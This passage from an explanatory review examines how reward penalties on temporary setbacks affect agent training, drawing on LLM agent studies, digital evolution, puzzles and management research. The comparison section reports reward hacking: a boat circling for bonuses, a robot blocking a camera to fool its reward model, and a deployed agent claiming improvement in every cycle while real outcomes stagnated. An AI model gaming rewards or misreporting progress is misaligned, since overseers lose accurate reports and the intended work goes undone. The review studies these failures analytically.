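| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of the science and engineering questions in MMLU-STEM. It fell on all three mathematics tests. The drop on AIME was three answers out of 120, so nearly half the text there could be cut with little loss of accuracy. The averages don't show whether the lost answers needed a long exploration. Fatemi and colleagues also cite a finding by Lee, Che and Peng that each problem has a minimum number of tokens, below which accuracy drops sharply.

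### Progress rewards that charge for broken work

Progress can be measured more clearly in agents that use software, because a program can inspect the state they have reached. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which automated checks decide whether a task is complete. One task asks the agent to move a wake-up alarm and turn off two others, which gives three checks. Training normally runs the checks once, at the end. Ma and colleagues instead ran them after every turn and rewarded the turn with half the change in the fraction of checks passed. Completing the task earned a further reward of 1.

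A turn that undoes progress therefore gets a negative reward. Ma and colleagues note that the tests for a programming task would fit the same method. Suppose an agent has 6 of 10 new tests passing and then restructures its program, which leaves only 2 passing. The reward for that turn is −0.2. If the agent goes on to pass all ten tests, it gets another 1.4, for a total of 1.2, compared with 0 for leaving the program alone. If the program stays broken, the total is −0.2. Restructuring therefore raises the expected reward only if it works more than one time in seven, whereas any chance of it working would be enough if the agent were rewarded only for success.

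The penalty is smaller than it first appears. Progress counts only checks that failed at the start, so an agent that breaks something that already worked isn't penalised until the final verdict. The checks also run only between turns, so an agent that makes all its edits in one turn never registers a loss, much as larger moves hid the increases in length in the Andrews–Curtis puzzles.

The table gives the percentage of 168 test tasks completed by models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs.

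| Training | 4 billion | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, success only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Best of four success-only methods | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Final progress added to each attempt's score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit with a discount factor of 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

Crediting progress to the turn that made it worked better than adding it to the score of the whole attempt. ProCredit's advantage over the best success-only method almost vanished for the largest model, which had fewer failed attempts to learn from. On 417 other tasks, some with unfamiliar apps, ProCredit beat GRPO by 6.5, 3.1 and 1.4 points.

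The last row measures a length penalty. At a discount factor of 0.95, each extra turn reduces the value of all later rewards by 5 per cent, which Ma and colleagues call a "length tax". They broke down the 9-billion-parameter model's results by difficulty, measured by how often GRPO-trained models succeeded.

| Tasks | Turns, no discount | Turns, discount 0.95 | Success, no discount | Success, discount 0.95 |
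|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The success rate on hard tasks halved. The smallest model's success rate fell less, from 20.2 to 17.9 per cent on hard tasks and from 73.8 to 69.0 per cent on medium ones. In a further test, Ma and colleagues applied the discount only when every attempt at a task had succeeded, so it mainly favoured shorter successes. This alone caused almost half of the 9-billion-parameter model's overall loss but did not harm the smallest model.

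Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting made the agents drop steps that the harder tasks required. This fits their figures, but they don't report which steps the agents dropped. The agents may have stopped looking things up or checking their work, rather than avoiding steps that would have set them back temporarily.

Discounting also increases the penalty for a setback itself, as in the five-state example. The turn-by-turn credit favours restructuring only when it works more than 24 per cent of the time if finishing the restructured program takes ten turns, or more than 67 per cent if it takes thirty. The experiment does not separate this effect from the general penalty for length, and it tests only two discount factors, too few to show at what value the damage begins.

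### Credit that a later loss can't take away

Progress rewards need not penalise steps that lose progress. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives failed attempts credit for steps that resemble a successful attempt at the same task. The method, SCPO, uses the longest successful attempt in the group as a guide. A separate language model rates how closely each step of a failed attempt matches each step of the guide. A close match earns credit only if the matching guide step comes later than any already credited.

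This credit is never negative, so an agent doesn't lose any by moving away from the goal, nor does it earn more by repeating earlier progress. The credit resembles the reward that Dersy and colleagues gave for reaching a new lowest number of dilogarithms. However, SCPO still penalises the steps of a failed attempt when it compares whole attempts. It also keeps the discounting used in GiGPO, the method it extends, which compares steps that different attempts take from the same state.

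Xu and colleagues compared SCPO with GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SCPO's success rate was 93.7 per cent on ALFWorld and 74.8 per cent on WebShop, compared with 86.7 and 65.0 per cent for GiGPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SCPO reached 95.3 and 77.5 per cent, compared with 90.8 and 72.8 per cent for GiGPO. Xu and colleagues took the GiGPO figures from the GiGPO paper instead of rerunning the method.

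They also removed the rule that credit never repeats. Overall success on ALFWorld fell from 93.7 to 90.1 per cent. Success fell from 88.6 to 66.5 per cent on one type of task, called Look, and from 90.9 to 77.8 per cent on tasks that involve placing two objects, but rose on three of the six types. The overall difference is uncertain because each version had only three training runs, and results on Look varied by more than 10 points between runs.

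Without the rule, an agent can earn reward for the same progress repeatedly, like the bicycle that circled its starting point. Neither version penalises lost progress, so the comparison shows the danger of rewarding the same progress twice but does not test the effect of penalising setbacks.

In another test, more relevant to detours, Xu and colleagues used the shortest successful attempt as the guide, and success fell by two points to 91.7 per cent. They suggest that a short guide concentrates credit on one efficient path and discourages exploration. The drop is smaller than the variation between runs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

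SCPO also showed no clear benefit in preliminary experiments on mathematics and code. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity ratings, which can't reliably distinguish a correct step from a subtly wrong one.

### A loss that cancels in the total but not in training

Chen and colleagues, whose test for loop-neutral rewards was described earlier, use such a reward in their method, ViStep-RL. Their agents work through series of images, for example reading the text in each one and later identifying which image contained a particular word. A program verifies a set of subgoals, some of which depend on others. The reward for each action is the change in the share of subgoals verified (with some partial credit for retrieving stored notes), minus a penalty equal to the average value of one subgoal if the action is an error. An agent that loses a subgoal and then regains it gets a net reward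 of zero for those changes, but is still penalised for any errors along the way.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, ViStep-RL completed 60.0 per cent of 200 test tasks with every subgoal verified, compared with 48.5 per cent for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the rates were 20.5 and 15.5 per cent. Both methods started from the same models and used the same number of attempts. Part of the gain came from a different way of updating the model. With the update method held fixed, the progress reward raised the larger model's rate from 53.5 to 60.0 per cent.

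Chen and colleagues also compared three rewards on the smaller model, using 500 tasks:

- rewarding the change in progress gave 25.8 per cent;
- removing the progress reward gave 23.8 per cent;
- rewarding the current level of progress at every step gave 22.6 per cent.

Rewarding the level therefore did slightly worse than giving no progress reward, which fits the earlier argument that rewarding the level encourages waiting. For the same reason, it isn't a clean test of how to treat losses.

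The way the method updates the model matters more for setbacks. Each action's weight in training depends on its own reward and on the rewards of other actions taken at a similar stage, but not on rewards that come later in the attempt. The weight never has the opposite sign to the action's own reward. An action that loses a tenth of the progress gets a weight of −0.25 or lower, even if it leads to complete success. The cancellation over the whole attempt doesn't help, because this learner doesn't add up the rewards from the whole attempt. In the five-state example, it would make the step from 4 to 6 less likely every time it tried it.

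This short-sighted update still did better (60.0 per cent) than one that gave every action the score of its whole attempt (54.0 per cent). A likely reason is that these tasks seldom require an agent to give up a subgoal, since later subgoals build on evidence gathered for earlier ones.

### A reward designed to prevent detours

vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps and a reward that penalises long routes directly. A language model acts as judge and decides which subgoals a task needs. The reward for an attempt is

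R = ½ × (subgoals reached / subgoals needed) + ½ × (subgoals needed / steps taken).

The second half, the quality term, is meant to stop the agent from reaching the goal by a long detour. On a task with four subgoals, finishing in four steps earns 1, in eight steps 0.75 and in sixteen steps 0.625. But reaching only three of the subgoals in four steps earns 0.875, more than finishing the task in eight. If the fourth subgoal really takes four extra steps, the agent gets a higher reward for stopping after three subgoals than for completing the task.

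The formula as published has a worse flaw. It doesn't cap the quality term, so an agent that reaches one subgoal and stops after a single step earns 0.125 + 2 = 2.125. The working program may have a cap, but even with a cap of 1, the agent would earn 0.625, the same as for completing the task in sixteen steps.

A second reward may offset some of this. The judge also rates each action 1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it pushed the task off course. Because the judge is given the whole attempt, it could rate a necessary step 1 even if that step looked like a loss. There is no automatic penalty for undoing a subgoal, so the treatment of a setback depends on how well the judge assesses what the task requires.

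Training on real phones raised the success rate on vivo's basic benchmark from 74.9 to 82.0 per cent, while training on recorded attempts lowered it to 73.9. In a separate comparison on a harder benchmark, a stricter judging procedure that scored each attempt five times raised success from 72.5 to 77.4 per cent. vivo AI Lab did not test the agent without the quality term, so the term's effect on useful and wasteful detours is unknown.

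### How to isolate the penalty on a setback

None of these experiments varies the penalty for a loss while holding the rest of the reward fixed, and none separates tasks where a loss is unavoidable from tasks where it isn't. ProCredit's discount test comes closest, because it changes a single number and reports results by difficulty, but the harder tasks in AppWorld may just be longer rather than more likely to require a loss.

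It is hard to find tasks that can't be solved without a temporary setback. For example, changing a function that many files use can make tests fail until every file matches, but a programmer can avoid this by keeping the old version alongside the new one until the end. Small puzzles are a safer choice because exhaustive searches can prove that a setback is necessary, as they have for millions of knot diagrams that need extra crossings under Reidemeister moves. A designer could give a language model these puzzles as text, along with others that have equally long solutions but need no setback.

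All the models would start from the same version and train on the same puzzles. Each would earn a reward for reaching a new lowest number of crossings, so none could collect extra reward by repeatedly adding and removing the same crossings. The models would differ only in the penalty for adding a crossing, which would range from zero upward in steps. If a larger penalty lowered success only on puzzles that require temporarily adding crossings, the penalty on that step would be the cause. If it lowered success equally on both kinds of puzzle, it would be disrupting training in some more general way.

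At each penalty level, the designer could also compare the total reward for a known solution with the reward for giving up. As described earlier, this check helps tell a bad ranking from a failure to learn. A similar experiment could test length penalties by raising the penalty per token in stages and comparing puzzles that have short solutions with puzzles that need long ones.

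## Evidence from digital evolution, puzzle solving and company management

The language-model experiments rarely show which steps a penalty discouraged. The temporary setback is easier to see in some older studies of evolution, human problem solving and business. But none of these studies involves training a neural network, so they can't show how large the effect is in an AI system.

### Harmful mutations in evolving programs

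In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) let computer programs evolve in Avida, a software platform for experiments on evolution. Each program, or *digital organism*, copies itself one instruction at a time and sometimes makes mistakes. The organisms compete for processing time and get more by performing any of nine logical operations. The easiest operations double an organism's share, while the hardest, EQU, multiplies it by 32. EQU compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree.

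An organism's *fitness*, its expected rate of reproduction, acts as the progress score. Selection favours mutations that raise fitness now, whether or not they bring the organism closer to EQU.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of an organism that could reproduce but perform none of the operations. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues traced the ancestry of the successful organisms and examined one line in detail. EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered it by less than 3 per cent, but two cut it by more than half.

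One of those two mutations came immediately before the one that produced EQU. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, an easy operation that multiplied reward by 2. The next mutation produced EQU but destroyed AND, which multiplied reward by 4. The organism's reward therefore halved and then rose eightfold, ending four times as high as before. A search that rejected every mutation that lowered reward would have rejected the first of these.

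The harmful mutation might have been there by coincidence, so Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU, and the organism lost EQU. In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, reversing it removed EQU.

These three mutations were necessary for the routes that evolution took, but not for every route to EQU. The other 20 populations did not depend on a harmful mutation at that point, although they may have depended on earlier ones that the test did not cover. Tracing the ancestors of successful organisms also leaves out the harmful mutations that never led to EQU.

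Selection did not remove the harmful mutations in time because low fitness slows reproduction without stopping it. An organism in Avida dies when a new one takes its place, and even a slow organism may copy itself before that happens. Reproduction is also asexual, so a harmful mutation stays in the same genome as any later useful one, whereas sexual reproduction could separate them.

Luck also mattered, because only two organisms had the genome that had just lost NAND. At Avida's error rate, any particular replacement of one instruction by another occurs in about one copy in 10,000, so a mutation that made up for the loss was unlikely to follow. But each population went through about 12 million genomes on average, so unlikely pairs of mutations had many chances to occur.

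In *From Bad to Good*, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) found a similar pattern in simulated RNA molecules that also reproduced asexually. Mutations that were initially harmful accumulated almost as fast as beneficial ones without holding back the population's progress, partly because some became beneficial while they were still spreading.

The progress score helped much more than it hurt. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations acquired it, even though they tested more genomes on average. When they removed the reward for just one or two of the easier operations, 34 per cent of populations still acquired EQU, compared with 46 per cent when all the operations earned rewards. That difference could be due to chance. (Novelty search, which rewards unfamiliar behaviour, is an attempt to do without such a score.)

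In an evolving population, a harmful mutation affects only the organisms that carry it. Training a network, by contrast, usually adjusts a single policy, so if a harmful step usually ends badly, the network becomes less likely to take it in every later attempt.

### A puzzle with an awkward return trip

In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. Someone has to row on every crossing, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. A natural progress score is the number of people on the far bank. The table shows how this score changes in a shortest solution.

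| Crossing | In the boat | People on the far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two cannibals go over | 2 |
| 2 | One cannibal comes back | 1 |
| 3 | Two cannibals go over | 3 |
| 4 | One cannibal comes back | 2 |
| 5 | Two missionaries go over | 4 |
| 6 | One of each comes back | 2 |
| 7 | Two missionaries go over | 4 |
| 8 | One cannibal comes back | 3 |
| 9 | Two cannibals go over | 5 |
| 10 | One cannibal comes back | 4 |
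| 11 | Two cannibals go over | 6 |

Every return trip in the river-crossing puzzle lowers the score, but the sixth crossing is the only one that brings two people back, and the puzzle cannot be solved without it. The map of the puzzle in *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost* (Knowles and Delaney, 2005) is almost a straight line, with a choice of ways forward only at the start and near the end.

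At this point the score favours sending one person back, because that loses less progress than sending two, but this breaks the rules whether that person is a missionary or a cannibal. The only two legal moves each bring two people back: the correct move, and one that returns the two missionaries who have just crossed. Both get the same score, but a solver who doesn't undo the last move will find the correct one.

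The setback disappears if the solver counts people only after each return trip. The score is then 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and finally 6. As in the Andrews–Curtis puzzles, treating two steps as one move hides the loss, although one round trip still leaves the score at 2.

Most people eventually solve the puzzle. Knowles and Delaney gave it to 70 students who had learned the rules and practised on a smaller version, and all but six finished within 20 minutes. In *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, Jeffries, Polson and colleagues (1977) compared four versions with different cover stories. The story didn't affect how many legal moves people needed, but it greatly affected how many illegal moves they made. It seems to have changed how well people applied the rules rather than how hard the route was to find.

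Jeffries and colleagues could account for both kinds of move with a model that combined a preference for moves that reduce the distance to the goal, a limited memory, and an imperfect check for illegal moves. This fits the idea that people judge moves by how close they seem to bring them to the goal. But another model might fit just as well, and total numbers of moves don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the sixth crossing.

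In *A production system model for human problem solving*, Schmalhofer and Polson (1986) used a larger puzzle with five missionaries, five cannibals and a boat that holds three. It can be solved in eleven crossings, but their 120 students made about 28 legal moves on average, plus four to seven illegal ones. Two-thirds of the students also saw a list of possible moves and the position each would lead to, but they did no better than the others and were no faster. Schmalhofer and Polson conclude that people don't work out the resulting position before they move.

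Their own model instead uses two rules of thumb: take many people over and bring few back, and keep equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on each bank. At the sixth crossing of the smaller puzzle, the correct move goes against the first rule but follows the second. The model chooses between the rules at random, and it can also reject a move that would undo the previous one.

Apparent progress is therefore probably only one influence on people's choices. Schmalhofer and Polson report that the model by Jeffries and colleagues predicted behaviour on the smaller puzzle but needed awkward extra assumptions to fit the larger one. They also say that Greeno showed in 1974 that the General Problem Solver, an early program that worked by reducing differences from the goal, does not directly model human problem solving.

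Young children seem to use a similar mixture. Klahr (1984), in *Pre-schooler's solution of problems with ambiguous sub-goals*, gave four- to six-year-olds puzzles that took four to seven moves to solve. Their choices fitted a strategy of looking two moves ahead for the goal, avoiding backtracking, and partly judging progress. Looking two moves ahead would not be enough in the five-state example, where the goal is three moves from the start.

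Knowles and Delaney also tested a penalty on one group of students, who had to stop and rate how pleasant ten words were when they let the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. This group made fewer illegal moves than the other students, but about as many legal ones. Illegal moves are never part of a solution, so the penalty did not fall on any step the students needed.

All these results come from people who were new to a puzzle. A reinforcement learner could attempt this one thousands of times and learn the value of every position, because there are so few. It would then have no reason to avoid the sixth crossing. A language model given the puzzle in words is more like the students, except that its training data probably included the solution.

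### Managers who see the loss coming

Managers may turn down a project they know is worthwhile because it would lower this quarter's profits. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20. To meet an earnings target, 80 per cent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent would delay a new project even at a small cost in value. To avoid uneven earnings, 78 per cent would give up some value, though two-thirds of them would give up only a little.

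In a question that came close to an experiment, Graham and colleagues asked executives how likely their company would be to go ahead with a particular project. The project had a return of 16 per cent, the company's cost of capital was 12 per cent, and the project was no riskier than the company's other business, so it would create value. But it would also reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents per share, when analysts expected $1.90.

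| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project and its cost are the same in every row. The probability drops most where the project would make the company miss its target. It is lower still when the company would miss the target even without the project, which surprised Graham and colleagues. A simple wish to hit the target doesn't explain this further drop.

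These executives knew about the better plan but rejected it because the score ranked it too low, which is one of the three causes described earlier. In the survey, 86 per cent agreed that meeting earnings targets builds credibility with investors, and 77 per cent that it helps a manager's reputation. If investors punish a missed target severely enough, turning down the project could be the manager's best choice. Investors judge a company by its earnings, and managers then change the business to meet the earnings target. This is an example of Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target).

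Executives may not act as they say they would, and only about 10 per cent of those approached took part. But Graham and colleagues also cite some evidence from behaviour. Erickson and colleagues found that firms paid extra tax to raise their reported earnings. In an experiment by Bhojraj and Libby, managers who were about to issue shares chose projects that they expected to maximise short-term earnings over projects with higher total cash flows.

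Graham and colleagues also cite work by Bartov and colleagues, who found that firms that met or beat analysts' forecasts often performed better afterwards, so hitting a target can be a sign of a healthy business. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013), a later survey of 169 chief financial officers, found that they considered sustainability and repeatability the most important features of high-quality earnings. Cutting research to meet a quarterly target seems inconsistent with that view. But the survey was about earnings quality, so it doesn't show how often managers give up long-term value.

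### Improvements that make things worse first

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) uses more than a dozen case studies and a simulation model to explain how a company can drift into short-term choices without anyone deciding to sacrifice its future. Maintenance and training take time away from production, so output falls at first and rises only later. Skipping them raises output at first and lowers it later. As equipment and skills decline, staff have to work harder to meet their targets, which leaves even less time for improvement, a cycle Repenning and Sterman call the *capability trap*.

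Managers can also draw the wrong lesson from the results. Suppose a manager pressures workers, and output rises by the equivalent of six hours per person per week. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and four from skipped training and maintenance. A manager who can't see the skipped work will credit all six hours to greater effort, three times the true figure. When output later falls because of the neglect, more pressure will seem to the manager like the obvious response.

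The chemical company Du Pont found in 1991 that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, while its equipment ran 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. A team modelled the problem and concluded that performance would have to get worse before it improved, because mechanics would have to keep repairing breakdowns while also shutting down working machines for planned maintenance. The team turned the model into a game so that staff could experience the whole process in a few hours.

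Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants that had not. This is better evidence than a single success story, but Repenning and Sterman don't report random assignment, so the plants that joined may have had more willing managers.

British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the programme in 1994, and its maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months. The managers had played the game and expected this, so they carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. However, BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, and some employees left while others became more determined to save it. The case therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the programme.

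Some improvements at Lima hardly required a setback. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane, which took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Members of the team had known how to do it for eight years. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to a belief that there was no time or money for improvement, so removing a penalty on short-term losses might not have been enough to end it.

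The designer of a reinforcement learner can change the reward or the discount factor and run the training again, whereas a company can't repeat a year under different targets. The managers at Lima also accepted the early costs because they had seen in the game how they would later fall. An agent without such a model has to learn from its own attempts that early losses can lead to later gains.

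## Comparison with reward-model over-optimisation and specification gaming

Managers who cut research to meet an earnings target illustrate Goodhart's law. AI researchers usually apply the law to two other failures. In *reward-model over-optimisation*, training optimises a learned score so far that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. In *specification gaming*, an agent meets its objective as written without achieving what the designer intended. Both failures involve rewarding the wrong behaviour, whereas penalising a temporary setback discourages steps that the long-term goal requires. The difference matters because a remedy for one failure can make another worse.

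### Pushing a learned score too far

Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Checking whether people like the resulting answers is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used most of them to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

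"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses reinforcement learning and a simpler method called *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper measures how far each method moves the language model from its starting behaviour with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

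The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

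Random errors in the smaller model could make the gains smaller than expected, but under the usual assumptions they wouldn't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

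Larger reward models and more labelled pairs both reduced the damage from over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 labelled pairs. The highest gold score each reward model could produce grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. If the gain in gold score were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 pairs would increase the gain by only about 40 per cent. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

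Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model, where the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of labelled pairs, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K is larger than the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit, because the labels give no information about answers that nobody compared. This explains why the gains stop, but not why quality then falls.

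### Satisfying the letter of the objective

The best-known example of specification gaming comes from a boat-racing game. Clark and Amodei reported the case in 2016, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the boat going round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. The agent was good at earning reward, but earning it didn't require racing. The agent that rode a bicycle in circles around its starting point exploited a similar loophole.

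*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports six weeks of observations of a deployed AI agent that worked in repeated cycles and judged its own progress. Its success criteria rewarded analysis, and the agent passed every cycle it evaluated while real-world outcomes stagnated. The behaviour reversed when a separate program began checking those outcomes.

One deployment can't establish the cause, so Park and Choi also ran a small controlled experiment that used simulated users to measure the effect of each change the agent made. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured outcome stayed the same or got worse in 56 per cent of them. When the agent's own verdict determined which changes were kept, later changes lost 19 per cent of the best result it had reached.

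A stronger judge, which read the full work and its own earlier verdicts, didn't solve the problem. Of the changes it accepted, 44 per cent made the outcome worse, and it rejected 38 per cent of the improvements. On another task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge stopped accepting changes that made the outcome worse. Park and Choi class the failure as specification gaming, but the experiment doesn't show that the agent was exploiting its verdicts, and it may only have misjudged its work.

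### How the three failures differ

| Question | Over-optimisation | Specification gaming | Penalised setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the score? | Bad answers score too high | Unintended behaviour scores too high | A necessary step scores too low |
| What happens during training? | The score rises; quality rises and then falls | The score rises without the intended result | The score and quality both stall |
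| Does more optimisation help? | Only before the peak | Usually not | Only if the good plan has the highest total |
| Does a longer horizon help? | Not when each answer gets a single reward | It can make things worse | Yes, if the payoff came too late to count |
| Does the final result reveal the failure? | Yes, to someone who can judge quality | Usually, to someone who knows the intention | It may show an unfinished task, but not a better plan |

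The difference in the first row matters less for whole plans than for single steps, because an agent chooses between plans by comparing their totals. In the five-state example, an extra penalty of 2 per unit of increase lowers the longer route's total from 4 to 0, below the dead end's 1. Adding 4 to the dead end's total instead would lead to the same choice. But the agent in the dead end has at least reduced the complexity from 4 to 3, whereas the boat has made no progress in the race.

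A longer horizon has opposite effects in these two cases. Suppose finishing the race earns 100 points and each circle earns 10. Finishing earns more if the agent has time for only five circles, but circling earns more if it has time for twenty. In the five-state example, by contrast, raising the discount factor from 0.6 to 0.9 gives the right plan the highest return.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found a weak pattern like the boat's in small simulated environments. Optimising a flawed reward caused slightly larger falls in true reward when agents gave more weight to later rewards. The discount factor explained at most about 1 per cent of the variation, so this is little reason to avoid long horizons.

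Inspecting the result is most useful when the behaviour is plainly wrong, as with the boat, but it can still mislead. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that fooled its reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp. When an objective penalises a necessary setback, the failure is harder to spot because the result may contain no error. If an agent stops at a ten-crossing diagram of the unknot, a mathematician can tell that the task is unfinished. But if the task is to make a quantum circuit as small as possible, the final circuit may give no sign that a smaller one exists.

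Checking real outcomes after every cycle, as Park and Choi recommend, would stop an agent from passing off analysis as progress. But if the check rejected every cycle without an immediate gain, it would also reject a redesign that loses users for two cycles before attracting more.

### When a scoring error affects learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify scoring errors by their effect on training. They study *policy-gradient* methods, which include GRPO and proximal policy optimisation. These methods generally make an answer more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average. In the simplest version of the theory, the strength of this push is the answer's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average.

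A *harmful* error gives a poor answer too much reward. If the poor answer outscores the best one, training can make it the policy's usual output. Even a middling reward can delay the discovery of a better answer.

A *benign* error has little effect. For example, an answer that scores below the starting average will usually become less likely anyway, so scoring it too low rarely matters. The exception is when it is the best answer, because training then pushes the policy away from the answer it should learn.

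A *beneficial* error speeds up learning by underrating a mediocre answer that the policy would otherwise learn to favour. In one of Shang and colleagues' experiments, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and all the others −1. Suppose the policy gives the best answer once in 1,000 attempts and the mediocre one once in ten. The average reward is then about −0.82, and training pushes the policy towards the mediocre answer about 89 times as strongly as towards the best one. As the policy shifts towards the mediocre answer, the average reward approaches 0.8, which leaves the best answer with only a small advantage while it is still rare.

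Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Lowering the mediocre answer's reward to −1 lets the policy move directly towards the best answer. If learning the mediocre answer makes the best one less likely, the policy may never reach the best answer, but the mediocre answer may do no harm if the two are similar enough.

A penalised setback can fall under the exception for the best answer. The two routes in the five-state example can be treated as complete answers, with a policy that starts by choosing each half the time. With an extra penalty of 2 per unit of increase, the longer route earns 0, below the average of 0.5, so training makes it less likely even though it is the only route that reaches the goal.

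The theory gives one reward to each complete output, so these results apply to a single step only by analogy. Shang and colleagues leave rewards for intermediate steps to future work. The analogy works best when the penalty on a step makes the whole plan score too low.

The comparison is weaker for another result, about errors on rare answers. If two reward functions differ only on answers the starting policy almost never gives, training on either leads to nearly the same policy for a limited time. This suggests that removing the penalty on a setback might make little difference at first if the agent almost never completes the plan. But the penalty also applies whenever the agent takes the setback and then fails, which may happen often, so removing it could matter more than the theory suggests.

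Partial credit can stall learning even when it penalises no step. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was initially much easier for the model, partial credit sometimes led it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

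In some cases where one instruction was much easier, however, models learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues also cite work by Sun and colleagues on models that almost never succeed at first. Those models did better when training started with partial credit and then switched to all-or-nothing rewards than when it used all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

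How often a reward model ranks two answers wrongly is therefore a poor predictor of how well training will go. Shang and colleagues adjusted this count to ignore errors that were probably benign, which usually improved its predictions across 13 reward models. But the adjusted count's correlation with the improvement from training stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### What the formal definitions cover

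Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the robot gets a reward only for cleaning the attic. The robot gets more reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen. If the robot instead gets equal rewards for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen, no two sets of rooms are ranked in opposite orders.

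This definition covers a proxy that penalises a setback too heavily, because the proxy then ranks the dead end above the longer route, while the true objective ranks the longer route higher. Heavy discounting can cause the same reversal.

However, the definition also covers almost every other imperfect reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if policies can choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally.

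It also does not cover some failures to learn. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it preserves the ranking of policies, but a poor potential could still lead the Q-learning agent described earlier to settle on the dead end.

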